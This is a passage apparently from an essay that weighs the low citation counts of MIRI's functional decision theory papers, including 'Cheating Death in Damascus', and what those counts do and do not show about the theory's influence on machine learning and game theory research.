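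Low citation counts may also discourage careful reading. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed some of their respondents how often others had cited a work before asking them to rate it. For works in the less-cited half of their field, seeing the count lowered ratings of quality, significance and novelty. Respondents also reported less careful reading of the works they rated poorly. A researcher who finds the FDT preprint on Google Scholar might therefore skim it if its citation count is modest.

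Given these studies, a MIRI paper would plausibly have had more citations if famous academics had written it or influential accounts had shared it. The FDT preprint came out in October 2017, over a year before the earliest tweet in Weissburg's data, and its authors had no standing in academic philosophy. But Yudkowsky had a large readership, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* had an academic co-author and appeared in a leading journal. Obscurity can't fully explain the low citation counts, because Schwarz and MacAskill both knew the theory well enough to publish detailed objections to it.

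### What a low count rules out and what it leaves open

Only enormous corrections for hidden citations and visibility would make *Cheating Death in Damascus* a famous paper. It has 13 recorded citations. Adding hidden citations at the average rate for the physics papers would bring the total to about 26, and multiplying that by the ratio between Komatsuzaki's papers and their counterparts would bring it to about 66. Even the ratio for cosmic inflation would raise the original 13 only to about 127. The physics and machine learning ratios may not suit philosophy at all, but they give a sense of scale. Similar corrections would also raise the counts of competing papers.

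A low citation count across all versions of the FDT papers, including preprints, would therefore show that they are not standard references in machine learning or game theory. It would also make widespread use in published research very unlikely, because reviewers and readers expect a source for a theorem, algorithm or definition that a result depends on. A low count from Scopus alone would be much weaker evidence for either conclusion.

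A low citation count would not show whether researchers had read the work and disagreed with it, or had picked up a useful way of thinking from a colleague. It also would not show whether engineers at AI companies had tried the ideas in unpublished work. MIRI kept much of its later research private, so even its own use of the theory would be hard to trace. None of these possibilities deserves much confidence without testimony or documents. A low count also would not settle whether FDT is correct, since most of the people who could have cited it never had to decide whether it was.

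Researchers can also take up a paper years after it appears. Most of the language-model experiments that cite *Robust Cooperation* began more than a decade after its publication, when programs that could read and write strategies became easy to build. Researchers may find a similar use for FDT as people deploy many copies of the same AI system, but there is still no agreed account of its counterfactuals, and MIRI no longer has a team devoted to finding one.
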